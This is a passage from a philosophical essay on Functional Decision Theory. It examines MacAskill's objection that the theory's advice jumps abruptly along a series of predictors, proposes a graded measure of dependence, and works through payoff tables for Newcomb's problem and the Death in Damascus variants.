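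To tell whether a forecast based on nationality depends on the agent's algorithm, we need to know how the predictor came to associate Scots with one-boxing, and how much of the Scots' behaviour has the same source as the agent's.

### Features that the agent controls

In another reply to MacAskill's essay, Vaniver offers a simpler test, which is for the agent to ask whether the predictor is using features she can control by deciding to take one box. She should take one box if he is, and both if he is using features she can't control, such as whether she is English or Scottish. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, regards a simulation as one realistic way to make a prediction depend on a decision. On this view, the hard part is turning a description in English into the right graph.

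"Control" has to mean here that the feature would have been different if the agent's algorithm had returned something else. It cannot have its usual causal meaning, because the predictor finished his work before she began to deliberate. Vaniver's test is therefore subjunctive dependence in plainer words. It still makes it easy to see why nationality is irrelevant in the simple version of the case, but it is less useful for MacAskill's other two examples.

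Suppose the predictor looks up what an agent did in ten earlier Newcomb problems and predicts that she will do the same again. She can't change the record, but the algorithm she is running also produced it. If the algorithm had exactly the same inputs each time, a different output today would mean different outputs then, and FDT would recommend taking one box. But she remembers the earlier rounds, so today's inputs are different. It is unclear whether she should suppose that only the eleventh output changes or that all eleven do.

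Wolfgang Schwarz raises the general form of this question in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a post that grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Suppose FDT returns one act for a first problem and a different act for a second. When an agent imagines FDT returning a different act for the first, may she hold its output for the second fixed? If she may, the record of ten choices stays as it is and she should take both boxes. If she may not, she should probably take one, but Schwarz notes that FDT would then sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different kind of problem.

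The green box is hard to classify as a case of prediction or mere correlation. If the agent's love of green overrides her deliberation, her algorithm doesn't control what she takes, and no theory's advice will make any difference. If the colour is something she weighs, the predictor knows something about her algorithm, namely what it tends to return when a box is green. This could be called a very small model of her. MacAskill says, fairly, that such a predictor isn't doing anything like running her algorithm, but Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for notes on paper and imperfect mental models. They don't say how much a model must contain before it counts.

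The same uncertainty affects one of the main practical arguments for FDT. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying of thirst in a desert, and a driver will take her to town only if he thinks she will pay him when they arrive. Once she is safe, neither CDT nor EDT gives her a reason to pay, and a driver who foresees this will leave her behind. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) says that an agent who follows FDT pays and so survives. It admits that a human driver is probably not a great predictor, but adds that people constantly leak information about the rules they live by.

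A commenter under that post disagrees about what FDT implies. The commenter says that the driver is reading facial expressions, which correlate with the passenger's decision in ways she can't control. On this view, he isn't running anything close to her algorithm, so an FDT agent would not pay him. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* takes a middle position on a similar case, in which a perceptive person has a good gut sense of who will take one box. It finds a real connection between the agent's decision process and the forecast, but argues that the agent should usually take both boxes because gut instinct is limited.

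Some of this disagreement may come from different assumptions about what the passenger's face reveals. If her expression reveals an intention she has just formed, it is an effect of her deliberation and would have been different had she reached a different conclusion. If it reveals only that she has an honest temperament, it is more like a lesion. She would need to know which of these the driver was responding to, and he may not know himself.

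A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out the general difficulty in 2020. An agent who follows CDT can treat the predictor as a black box, but for FDT someone has to specify how the predictor makes his predictions and why he sometimes gets them wrong.

### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill's second objection would apply even if every method were known in full. He imagines a physical process, S, like the lesion in the smoking case. S tends to make people take one box and also tends to put the million in the opaque box. No predictor is involved, so FDT recommends taking both boxes despite the correlation. He then describes two ways of changing S gradually until there is a predictor.

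In the first series, a person between S and the box looks at S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the million in. MacAskill expects a supporter of FDT to switch to one-boxing, since someone is now making a prediction. He thinks it arbitrary that this should matter when S still has the same influence on the money. In intermediate cases, the onlooker understands little or nothing of what he is doing. At some level of sophistication, the onlooker would stop being just a link in a causal chain, and FDT's advice would suddenly change.

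Vaniver denies that FDT has to switch in this series. An FDT agent would take one box only if she thought that S depended on her decision, but in the simplest graph her decision depends on S. Suppose, for example, that half the population has S, and that 99 per cent of those with S take one box, compared with 1 per cent of those without it. If S fills the box directly, the probability of a full box is one half whatever the agent's algorithm returns, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. If an onlooker fills the box whenever he sees S, the probability is still one half and two-boxing is still better by $1,000.

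Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, uses a similar case against a possible repair of FDT. Under the repair, an agent counts only her correlations with the outputs of other algorithms. The blogger imagines an algorithm that checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is now correlated with an algorithm's output, so under the repaired theory she shouldn't smoke. The example defeats the repair but not FDT as Vaniver understands it, because the checking algorithm responds to the lesion and not to anything her own algorithm returns.

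Vaniver's reply works as long as the onlooker responds only to S. But MacAskill's onlooker sees that S will make this particular agent take one box, and he could see this in more than one way. He might apply the rule "If S is present, fill the box", or he might work through how a person with S would reason about the two boxes and what she would conclude. If her algorithm had returned something else while S stayed the same, an onlooker applying the rule would still have filled the box, but one who worked through her reasoning might not have. Other onlookers fall between these two, following some of her reasoning and guessing the rest.

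The second series also ends with a predictor, but it has no onlooker. Instead, MacAskill has S itself grow more complicated and more like an agent. He doesn't spell out the stages, but they might be those in the table, where every device is right about 99 per cent of one-boxers and 99 per cent of two-boxers.

| What fills the opaque box | FDT's advice |
|---|---|
| A chemical reaction to one of the agent's genes | Both boxes |
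| A device that looks up a hundred facts about her genes and childhood in a table | Probably both |
| A device that also scores her answers to questions about similar choices | Unclear |
| A program that works through a simplified version of her reasoning | Unclear |
| A full simulation of her deliberation | One box |

EDT recommends taking one box throughout, and CDT recommends taking both. One could add intermediate devices until each differed from the next by a single component. Somewhere in the series, FDT would give opposite recommendations for two nearly identical devices. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny change in the physical make-up of S should affect what the agent ought to do.

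Demski and Vaniver both reply that every decision theory changes its advice suddenly somewhere. When advice changes in an ordinary decision, though, one can usually say which quantity passed which threshold and why that quantity matters. The devices in this series differ in how many facts they use, how they combine them, and how closely their workings resemble the agent's. FDT's supporters have not said which of these differences matters, or how much of it is enough. This is the strongest part of the objection, and Demski and Vaniver's reply doesn't answer it.

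One candidate is whether the device creates someone else who faces the same choice. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that if a predictor simulates an agent, she can't know whether she is the original or the simulation, and must choose for both. That would put the switch close to the last row. A commenter under the post asks about a predictor who instead deduces what the agent will do by carefully analysing her brain. The commenter expects FDT to give the same advice, but the agent no longer has any particular reason to suspect that she is a simulation. FDT's case for one-boxing could rest on the agent's uncertainty about who she is, or on the predictor and the agent working out the same function. Both rationales cover a full simulation, but only the second covers the predictor who analyses her brain, so they put the switch in different places.

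### Dependence without correlation

A theory of what else would change if an agent's algorithm gave a different output would show where the switch belongs. FDT's supporters agree that they don't have one, and Schwarz considers this a serious gap because anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If an agent supposes that a function returns something it doesn't, she can derive that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it holds a round square. The lesion would then depend on her algorithm as much as the forecast does, so no line could separate the two. MacAskill has a related worry. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, he gets one with radically different laws of nature and nothing of value in it.

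Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose something impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem. Such agents are possible, so no contradiction follows. But she would still need a rule for what to hold fixed. People with S are more likely to be the kind who take one box, and the new supposition doesn't by itself determine whether she should imagine herself with S or without it.

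Bentham's Bulldog considers the most obvious rule, asking what the agent would expect if she learned that her algorithm returns "one box". This gives definite answers, but they are ordinary conditional probabilities. Learning that she is disposed to take one box would make her more confident that she has a gene for one-boxing, and learning that she is disposed to smoke would make her more confident that she has the lesion. FDT would become a form of EDT and lose the verdicts meant to distinguish it from EDT.

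According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT therefore needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are linked that is not the correlation between their decisions. The measure also has to ignore irrelevant likenesses, such as whether two agents make similar jokes. The blogger thinks it obvious that no single measure of this sort is the right one. Without it, FDT would have nothing to say about any predictor who wasn't running an exact simulation. (MacAskill has a further argument, that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running, which would leave even exact simulations in doubt.)

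Demski's comments on MacAskill partly answer this argument. CDT takes a causal graph as given, so if FDT is incomplete because it relies on a structure it doesn't supply, CDT is too. Demski also doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn than the structure FDT needs. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might more easily conclude that it controls the copy than work out that the two run on separate computers with no causal link.

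The comparison is a fair reply to the charge that FDT is unfinished. But, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, people know how to test for causal dependence by experiment but have no established method of testing for other kinds. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* applies much the same experimental standard to a predictor who uses a gene. It says that to count that correlation, we would need a scenario in which we saw the gene change with the agent's decision. If the predictor instead uses a simulation, an experimenter could alter the agent's reasoning and the simulation's together and watch the forecast change.

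This suggests a reply to Bentham's Bulldog. Whether one thing responds to changes in another is different from how strongly the two are correlated, and it does not depend on shared jokes. Causation is not a degree of correlation either, but few people conclude from this that there are no facts about what causes what.

The reply is least convincing in the middle of the series, for example with the program that works through a simplified version of the agent's reasoning. That program might copy how she weighs money against risk but leave out her habit of having second thoughts. Its forecast would then have been different if she had reached another decision by weighing the money differently, but not if she had reached it through second thoughts. FDT has her suppose that the output of her reasoning is different, but it doesn't specify which step made it different.

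## Whether a sudden change of advice is a fault

MacAskill objects that a tiny change in a device can reverse FDT's advice. Taken literally, this objection would count against almost any theory of choice. Vaniver replies with the example of two hotels at different prices. Suppose the rooms are equally good, hotel B charges $100, and hotel A lowers its price from $110 to $90 a cent at a time. A traveller should book B when A costs $100.01 and A when it costs $99.99. The advice reverses over a difference of two cents, which she would hardly notice.

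Vaniver's other example is insurance. If the chance of a loss rises smoothly, a person should at some point switch from not buying cover to buying it. If a policy costs $500 and pays out $100,000, a buyer who cares only about her average wealth should switch when the chance of a loss passes 0.5 per cent.

Any theory that recommends the best option will change its advice suddenly when a different option becomes the best, even if the options' values change very slowly. Demski makes the same point with two acts worth 0.999 and 1, where a very small change could reverse the recommendation. Demski concludes that MacAskill's complaint isn't about discontinuity, unless MacAskill finds EDT and CDT just as implausible.

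### Jumps in advice and jumps in value

The switch between hotels is harmless because the traveller is almost indifferent when it happens. If she misreads the price by a cent and books the wrong room, she loses about a cent. Similarly, insurance is worth $1 more than it costs when the chance of a loss is 0.501 per cent, and $1 less when the chance is 0.499 per cent. In both examples, the value of each option changes gradually, even though the ranking of the options changes suddenly.

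FDT's switch may not be like this. Every device in MacAskill's series, as filled in above, is 99 per cent accurate. Under FDT, one-boxing is worse than two-boxing by $1,000 when the device reacts to a gene, and better by $979,000 when it runs a full simulation. If adding one component turns a mere correlation into subjunctive dependence, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from the first figure to the second, and there is no device in between for which the agent is nearly indifferent. By FDT's calculation, an agent who misjudges the line by one component can then lose almost a million dollars.

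FDT's usual definition suggests a jump of this kind, since two systems either compute the same function or they don't. The comparison with hotels therefore supports FDT only if dependence can also be partial, so that the values of the two options get closer together before they cross.

### A strength of dependence

Partial dependence is easy to put into Newcomb's problem. Let d be the probability that the prediction follows the output of the agent's algorithm. With the remaining probability, 1 − d, something else settles the prediction, and the opaque box is full with a fixed chance p whatever the algorithm returns. The two options then have these values:

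One box: $1,000,000 × d + $1,000,000 × (1 − d) × p

Both boxes: $1,000,000 × (1 − d) × p + $1,000

The term with p is the same in both lines, so it cancels. One-boxing is better by $1,000,000 × d − $1,000. The agent is indifferent at d = 0.001 and should take both boxes below that value and one box above it. The table gives the values when p is one half.

| d | Take one box | Take both boxes | Advantage of one box |
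|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | $500,250 | $500,750 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.002 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $750,000 | $251,000 | $499,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

If d can take every value from 0 to 1, FDT's switch is as harmless as the traveller's, because a change of 0.0001 in d alters the advantage by only $100 anywhere in the table. But if d can only be 0 or 1, only the top and bottom rows are possible, and the advantage jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000.

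EDT has a threshold too. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, which Neal requires to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing has an evidential value of R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. These are equal when 2R = 1.001, so R is 50.05 per cent, the figure mentioned earlier. An EDT agent is close to indifferent near that accuracy, so her switch is no cause for concern either.

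The two thresholds are the same. A predictor who follows the agent's algorithm with probability d and otherwise tosses a fair coin is right with probability d + (1 − d)/2. When d is 0.001, the predictor is right 50.05 per cent of the time.

EDT and FDT give different figures for the advantage of one-boxing when whatever determines the rest of the predictions is correlated with the agent's choice. The predictor who goes by eye colour, which the agent doesn't know, has an accuracy of 99 per cent and a d of 0. EDT puts the advantage of one-boxing at $979,000, and FDT puts it at −$1,000. EDT also gives $979,000 for every device in MacAskill's series, because all of them are equally accurate, and CDT gives −$1,000 for every one. Only FDT's figure has to change from one of these values to the other along the series.

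### Whether causal decision theory has the same problem

Demski argues that CDT does have to change its advice suddenly in other series of problems. Two problems can be equivalent under EDT but differ in their causal structure. If a coin decides which structure applies, a small change in the coin's bias can change CDT's advice.

Suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability c. If it lands heads, someone watches the agent choose and then puts the million in the opaque box only if she has left the other box behind. If it lands tails, a perfect predictor has already put the million in only if it predicted that she would leave the other box behind. The agent doesn't see the coin. One-boxers always get the million and two-boxers never do, so under EDT the advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 whatever c is. Under CDT the advantage is $1,000,000 × c − $1,000, because her choice affects the contents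 only if the coin lands heads. A CDT agent should therefore take both boxes when c is 0.0009 and one box when c is 0.0011.

So CDT does switch its advice after a minute change that leaves all the evidence unchanged. But this is another harmless switch, since the advantage of one option over the other only goes from −$100 to $100. MacAskill could accept it and still object to a jump of nearly $1,000,000 in that advantage.

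CDT's values can also jump. Suppose the opaque box is full, and a wire runs from the transparent box to a machine that empties the opaque box if the agent takes both. One-boxing is better by $999,000 as long as a single strand of the wire is intact, but two-boxing is better by $1,000 once that strand is cut. Nobody thinks this discredits CDT, because the last strand determines whether taking both boxes empties the opaque one.

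A leap in value is therefore a fault only when nothing in the situation changes enough to explain it. An experimenter can test whether the wire still works. FDT's supporters would need to point to something in the series of devices that changes as abruptly as a wire breaking, and it is hard to see what that could be, because the series is built to change gradually.

Neal defends a version of CDT that might face the same difficulty. He argues that only a predictor who simulates people's thoughts could be almost perfectly accurate. Functionalists hold that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulation would be conscious, and the agent could not tell whether she was the simulation or the original. CDT then recommends taking one box, because if she is the simulation, her choice causes the prediction.

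Let q be the agent's probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares only about the money the original receives. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is not, so it is better when q exceeds 1 in 1,001. Her confidence can rise gradually as the devices become more sophisticated. But even if she knew exactly how each device worked, she would still want to know which was the first to have a mind that she might be. CDT avoids the problem in MacAskill's series only if that question never arises or has an answer.

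### Dependence as something the agent is unsure of

The d in the table is a probability. On the simplest reading, the agent thinks the prediction either depends on her algorithm or doesn't, and d is her confidence that it does. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay has this reading in mind when imagining an agent who isn't sure whether she faces a smoking lesion or a Newcomb problem. As the lesion becomes more likely, the value of one-boxing falls and the value of two-boxing rises, and at some point they cross.

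*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* builds a decision procedure around this idea. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for a process elsewhere that matches her own decision process, and calculates what she would gain by choosing as if the two had to agree. She weights that gain by the probability that the match is real, and assigns the remaining probability to the world behaving as CDT assumes.

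This explains some reactions that a simple rule in favour of one-boxing does not. A commenter under *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* would take both boxes if the opaque one held at most $1,000.01, because risking $1,000 to gain one more cent seems foolish, and wonders whether a one-boxer who agrees has added an arbitrary parameter to the theory. No extra parameter is needed, because the break-even value of d is always the sure gain divided by the prize. Here that is 1,000 ÷ 1,000.01, or about 0.99999, and hardly anyone could be that confident that a prediction depended on them.

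At the usual stakes, however, the break-even value is so low that uncertainty about where the line falls can lead an agent to take one box very early in MacAskill's series. Suppose the series has 1,000 steps, and the agent thinks the line is equally likely to fall at any of them. Her confidence that the device depends on her algorithm rises by 0.001 at each step, so she should take one box from the second step on, when the device is still little more than a chemical reaction to a gene. In practice, an FDT agent might therefore take both boxes far less often than MacAskill expects.

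But the same arithmetic applies to the smoking lesion, where the stakes are also $1,000 and $1,000,000. The agent should smoke, as FDT recommends, only if she is at least about 99.9 per cent sure that the lesion doesn't depend on the output of her algorithm. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* holds that there is no plausible match between a lesion and a decision, so its agent smokes. That is reasonable for someone who is sure how subjunctive dependence works, but 99.9 per cent is a demanding level of confidence for anyone who accepts that we still lack a theory of it.

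Uncertainty has a more serious limit as a reply to MacAskill. He can stipulate that the agent knows every detail of the device. If dependence is all or nothing, her d is then 0 or 1, and the sudden change of advice returns, because her earlier uncertainty only hid it from her.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts the switch and allows several, in different directions. Its agent usually takes both boxes when the predictor is a shrewd human judge, and one box when it is a simulator. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box when simulated and both in reality, and leaves with $1,001,000. According to the essay, each reversal marks the point where a match that she can use appears or changes. This explains the clear cases well, especially the last, because the agent's new ability gives her an option she lacked. But for two devices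 that differ by one component, it replaces the question of where dependence begins with the question of where a match begins.

Demski suggests that the informed agent need not reach 0 or 1, because what would follow from a different output may be subjective, like a Bayesian's starting probabilities, rather than a fact she could discover. Two people who knew everything about a device could then reasonably assign it different values of d. This would remove the hidden cutoff, but if one of them took both boxes, we couldn't say that was wrong. Demski grants that already having some indeterminacy is no reason to welcome more.

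### Dependence as a matter of degree

The alternative is to treat d as a fact about the predictor. This is straightforward if the predictor's method involves chance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which tests learning programs on Newcomb's problem, uses such a predictor. If its accuracy is α, it behaves as though it followed the agent's policy with probability 2α − 1 and tossed a fair coin otherwise. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, it follows the agent's policy 60 per cent of the time. The boxes hold $10 and $1, so one-boxing becomes the better policy when d exceeds 0.1, or an accuracy of 55 per cent.

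Here d is an objective chance, like the bias of a coin, and even a fully informed agent may have to use an intermediate value. But on each occasion the predictor depends on the agent either completely or not at all. MacAskill's devices don't vary in this way, since the program that works through a simplified version of the agent's reasoning, for example, does the same thing every time. It would have to depend on her partially each time.

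Demski's fairy tale is a more promising model because it has no randomness. Suppose again that 10 per cent of Scots would choose along with the agent, but that the predictor now fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box. If the agent's algorithm gave a different output, that share would change by 10 percentage points, so d is 0.1 and one-boxing is better by $99,000. If only 1 Scot in 1,000 chose along with her, she would be indifferent.

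With the earlier predictor, who follows the majority, the values do jump, because a majority rule has a sharp threshold. But an agent who doesn't know the figures won't see a jump. Suppose she thinks that one-boxing Scots outside her group are equally likely to make up any share of the population from 0 to 90 per cent. Her group decides the majority only if that share is between 40 and 50 per cent, which has a probability of 1 in 9. So d is about 0.11, and she should take one box.

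Demski's model gives definite numbers because each Scot either chooses along with the agent or doesn't, so the degree comes from counting people. The model doesn't cover a Scot who read half of the tale, or who read it and forgot most of it. A single device that partly resembles the agent is like such a Scot, so the model doesn't cover it either.

For the device, one could instead count the ways the agent's algorithm might have reached a different answer. The program described earlier copies how she weighs money against risk but omits her second thoughts. If 70% of the ways she could have come to take both boxes go through the weighing and 30% go through second thoughts, d would be 0.7. This seems to me the right form for a theory of degrees, but the percentages are invented.

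Deriving real ones would require specifying how to weigh different routes to an output that the algorithm does not return.

The forum post *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* uses a test in which the agent's source code is changed. This test avoids impossible suppositions and already treats dependence as a matter of degree. The post also notes that a predictor can pass the test without computing the agent's function. The predictor might watch how the agent behaves in other games, infer something about her code, and predict her choice better than chance.

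Suppose such a predictor would fill the box with probability 0.8 if the agent had run one-boxing code from the start, and with probability 0.3 if the agent had run two-boxing code. The difference, 0.5, is a natural value for d. For the predictor who looks at eye colour, both probabilities are one half and d is 0. This measure comes in degrees and excludes mere correlation, and FDT needs both properties. Sjölander's causal models could represent it, since they include a separate variable for the agent's decision theory.

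Its weakness is that many programs take one box. One might be generous and trusting in every game, which the predictor would easily spot. Another might behave exactly like the agent's present code until the last moment and then leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor would treat that program just as he treats the agent now, so d would be 0. The choice of comparison programs therefore determines d, and the post gives no rule for making that choice.

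A purely evidential reading of d needs no comparison programs, but it turns FDT into a form of EDT, as Bentham's Bulldog objected. On this reading, d is the chance of a full box given that her algorithm returns "one box", minus the chance given that it returns "both". Nobody doubts that these probabilities exist and vary smoothly. But d is then 0.98 for the predictor who goes by eye colour, so FDT no longer separates prediction from mere correlation.

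In 2019 comments, Demski reported a similar result from more technical work on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method can handle an agent's uncertainty about her own algorithm's output, but Demski said it had so far yielded only a kind of evidential conditional, which behaves more like FDT in some problems but not in general. Smoothness is easy to get from evidence but much harder to get from a relation that is supposed to disregard some of it.

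### Vague lines and arbitrary ones

FDT's defenders might answer MacAskill that the theory doesn't need an exact line. Many useful distinctions lack one. Day and night differ in how much sunlight there is, even though there is no exact minute at which one becomes the other. A term is vague if it has borderline cases, and a cutoff is arbitrary if there is no better reason to put it in one place than in another nearby. The distinction between day and night is vague, but it needs an arbitrary cutoff only when someone has to pick a minute, for instance to decide when drivers must turn on their headlights.

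"Depends on her algorithm" could be vague in the same way. It would clearly apply to a simulation and clearly not to a gene, and some devices between them would be borderline cases. That would be enough to rebut the claim that prediction and mere correlation are not really different. MacAskill says that there is no sharp line between them, but a vague line could still be worth drawing.

An agent in front of the boxes still has to choose, though. If dependence is vague but its consequences are all or nothing, then under FDT one option is far better, but the theory doesn't determine which. Lawmakers can settle such a case by picking a cutoff, as they do with the voting age, even though people don't suddenly become wiser at eighteen. A theory of rational choice can't pick a cutoff for convenience, because it is supposed to identify which choice is actually rational.

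Day and night cause less trouble because drivers can respond to the amount of light, slowing down a little as it fades without deciding when night begins. FDT could do the same if there were a quantity underlying dependence, even an inexact one. Suppose the best theory of degrees placed the simplified model of the agent's reasoning somewhere between d = 0.2 and d = 0.6 but couldn't narrow the range. One-boxing would then be better by between $199,000 and $599,000. The vagueness wouldn't affect the agent's decision, because she should take one box on every value in the range.

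At these stakes, only devices whose range included 0.001 would leave her without clear advice. Such devices would barely respond to her reasoning, and an error about them would usually cost little. But if the transparent box held $400,000, the break-even value would be 0.4, in the middle of the range. One-boxing could then be anything from $200,000 worse to $200,000 better than two-boxing, and she could know everything about the device and still have no answer from FDT.

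## Death in Damascus and the murder lesion

In Newcomb's problem, two sums of money determine the strength of dependence, d, at which FDT switches its advice. In Death in Damascus and its variants, where the agent tries to hide from Death, the agent's beliefs can also move this switching point. CDT's advice in these problems can change while the agent is still deliberating, which doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem. The same instability arises in Murder Lesion, a related problem in which a brain lesion takes Death's place. Together, the cases test whether FDT has a good reason to treat a predictor and a lesion differently.

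### An appointment with Death

Gibbard and Harper introduced Death in Damascus in 1978. Armendt (2019) quotes their version of the old story behind it in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

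In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares assign dollar values to the problem. An agent in Damascus values her life at $1,000. She can stay where she is or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday Death predicted which city she would be in, and his predictions are never wrong. He will go to the city he predicted, and she will die if she is there too.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
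|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Under CDT, her choice cannot affect where Death goes, so the value of each option depends on where she thinks he will be. If she is 90 per cent confident that she will stay, she is also 90 per cent confident that he will be in Damascus, because Death never errs. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so she should flee. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. If she then leans toward staying, fleeing starts to look better again.

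In a reply to a reader on MIRI's post about the paper, Soares says that a machine following the CDT formula exactly would loop forever or crash. Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius avoid this by having the agent adjust her credences (degrees of confidence) gradually, until deliberating gives her no new information. Let q be her credence that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − q), and fleeing is worth $1,000 × q − $1. She reaches equilibrium when the two are equal, at q = 0.5005. Since Death never errs, her credence that she will stay must also be 0.5005.

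At the equilibrium she is indifferent, and Joyce holds that she may either stay or flee. Levinstein and Soares assume that she decides by a mental coin toss weighted to match her credences, and that Death can foresee the result. She then flees slightly less than half the time, paying $1 for the journey when she does, and dies whether or not she flees.

Armendt doesn't regard the instability as a fault, because when CDT's advice changes, the agent has acquired new information, and each piece of advice is right for the beliefs she holds then. She doesn't need to reach the equilibrium before she acts, and if she can see where her deliberation is heading, she may as well just pick an option. This is sensible when either option might work, but here the agent knows that neither will save her and that one of them costs a dollar.

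The Alignment Forum's entry *Death in Damascus* describes a way to take more of her money. A bookmaker offers her a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives, and she must decide on the ticket and the city together. The entry assumes an agent who is almost sure that fleeing would save her, but an agent at the equilibrium would also want the ticket. Under CDT, she gives herself about an even chance of survival in either city, so she values the ticket at about $5.50, buys it, and always loses her dollar.

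Under FDT, Death's location depends on the output of the agent's algorithm. If it returns "stay", she dies in Damascus, and if it returns "flee", she dies in Aleppo and is a dollar poorer, so she stays. Becoming sure that she will stay gives her no reason to reconsider, because she never considers a case in which she flees and Death fails to predict it. Staying saves her only a dollar, though, and she dies whichever theory she follows.

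### A coin and a mountain

The choice matters more in the philosopher Arif Ahmed's Random Coin (2014). Travel between the cities is now free, and for $1 a merchant will sell the agent a truly random coin that she can use to choose a city. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but he can only guess how it will land. Buying it therefore raises her chance of survival from zero to one half.

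CDT nevertheless advises against buying it. Whatever the agent believes about Death's location, the values of the two cities under CDT add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. Buying the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Under FDT, Death would be waiting in either city if her algorithm returned that city, so each city is worth nothing and she should buy the coin. EDT also recommends buying it.

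Some defenders of CDT doubt that the coin is clearly the right choice. Lu argues in *On Dicing with Death* that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can predict people so well but not a coin. Lu thinks the intuition in favour of the coin is no longer secure once we consider possible explanations.

Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, points out that Ahmed assumes Death can foresee how the agent will resolve her indecision. If Death can't, an agent who follows CDT and remains undecided survives half the time without paying for a coin. If Death can, an undecided agent knows that she will die, so any definite choice looks better to her than remaining undecided. Schwarz concludes that CDT may then have no equilibrium, which he finds a little awkward but not absurd. Suppose the agent had to give up her arms to use the coin. Once she was confident that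 she would do so, going straight to a city would seem to offer the same chance of survival with her arms intact. According to FDT, Death would have foreseen this change of mind, so she can't keep her arms and still have that chance of survival.

Levinstein and Soares designed another case, Death on Olympus, to count against every standard version of CDT. Both cities are free to enter, and the agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she talks with the gods, which she values at $1,501. Dying on Olympus is therefore worth $500 to her, and surviving there is worth −$1.

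| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Each city beats Olympus wherever Death is, so CDT never recommends the climb, whatever the agent believes. She ends up dead in a city with nothing. An agent who follows FDT supposes that Death will be wherever her algorithm sends her, so she compares $500 on Olympus with nothing in either city and climbs.

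Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* traces CDT's difficulties to a principle about events that the agent's choice can't cause or prevent. If two acts are equally rational supposing that such an event doesn't happen, the principle lets her compare them by considering only what follows if it does. Orthodox CDT satisfies this principle, which sounds like common sense, as dominance reasoning does. FDT has to reject it when Death's location is causally independent of the agent's choice but depends on her algorithm.

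### Where the advice changes

So far, Death's location has depended completely on the agent's algorithm. Now let d be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise Death is equally likely to be in either city and never on Olympus. A city is safe only if Death isn't following her algorithm and has gone to the other city, so each city is worth $500 × (1 − d). The coin is worth $499 whatever d is. Olympus is worth $500 × d − $1 × (1 − d).

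| d | Go to a city | Buy the coin | Climb Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $499 | −$1 |
| 0.002 | $499 | $499 | about $0 |
| 0.5 | $250 | $499 | $249.50 |
| 0.51 | $245 | $499 | $254.51 |
| 1 | $0 | $499 | $500 |

FDT recommends buying the coin in Random Coin once d exceeds 0.002, and climbing in Death on Olympus once d exceeds about 0.5005. The second threshold is much higher because a climber gives up a good chance of surviving in a city, whereas a buyer of the coin gives up only a dollar.

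This calculation also deals with a case that troubles Schwarz. Death is now right only 60 per cent of the time, but his sister will kill the agent at once if the agent ends up unsure what to do. The agent should surely choose one of the cities, yet CDT recommends the other city as soon as she settles on one. If Death gets his accuracy by following her algorithm with probability 0.2 and otherwise choosing a city at random, each city is worth $400 under FDT, so she can pick either and has no reason to change her mind.

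The thresholds also depend on what the agent thinks Death would do if he weren't following her algorithm. Suppose he would be in Damascus with probability 0.9, perhaps because he has more business there. Aleppo is then worth $900 × (1 − d), and the coin is worth buying only if d exceeds about 0.446. The threshold for climbing Olympus rises to about 0.643. In the original Death in Damascus problem, FDT now recommends paying the dollar to flee unless d exceeds 0.99875. Below that value, the chance that Death isn't following her algorithm makes Aleppo safer by enough to justify the $1.

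These switching points follow from the payoffs and the agent's beliefs, so nobody has to pick them. But the calculation requires a value of d, and it doesn't provide a way to find that value for a particular Death.

### A lesion in Death's place

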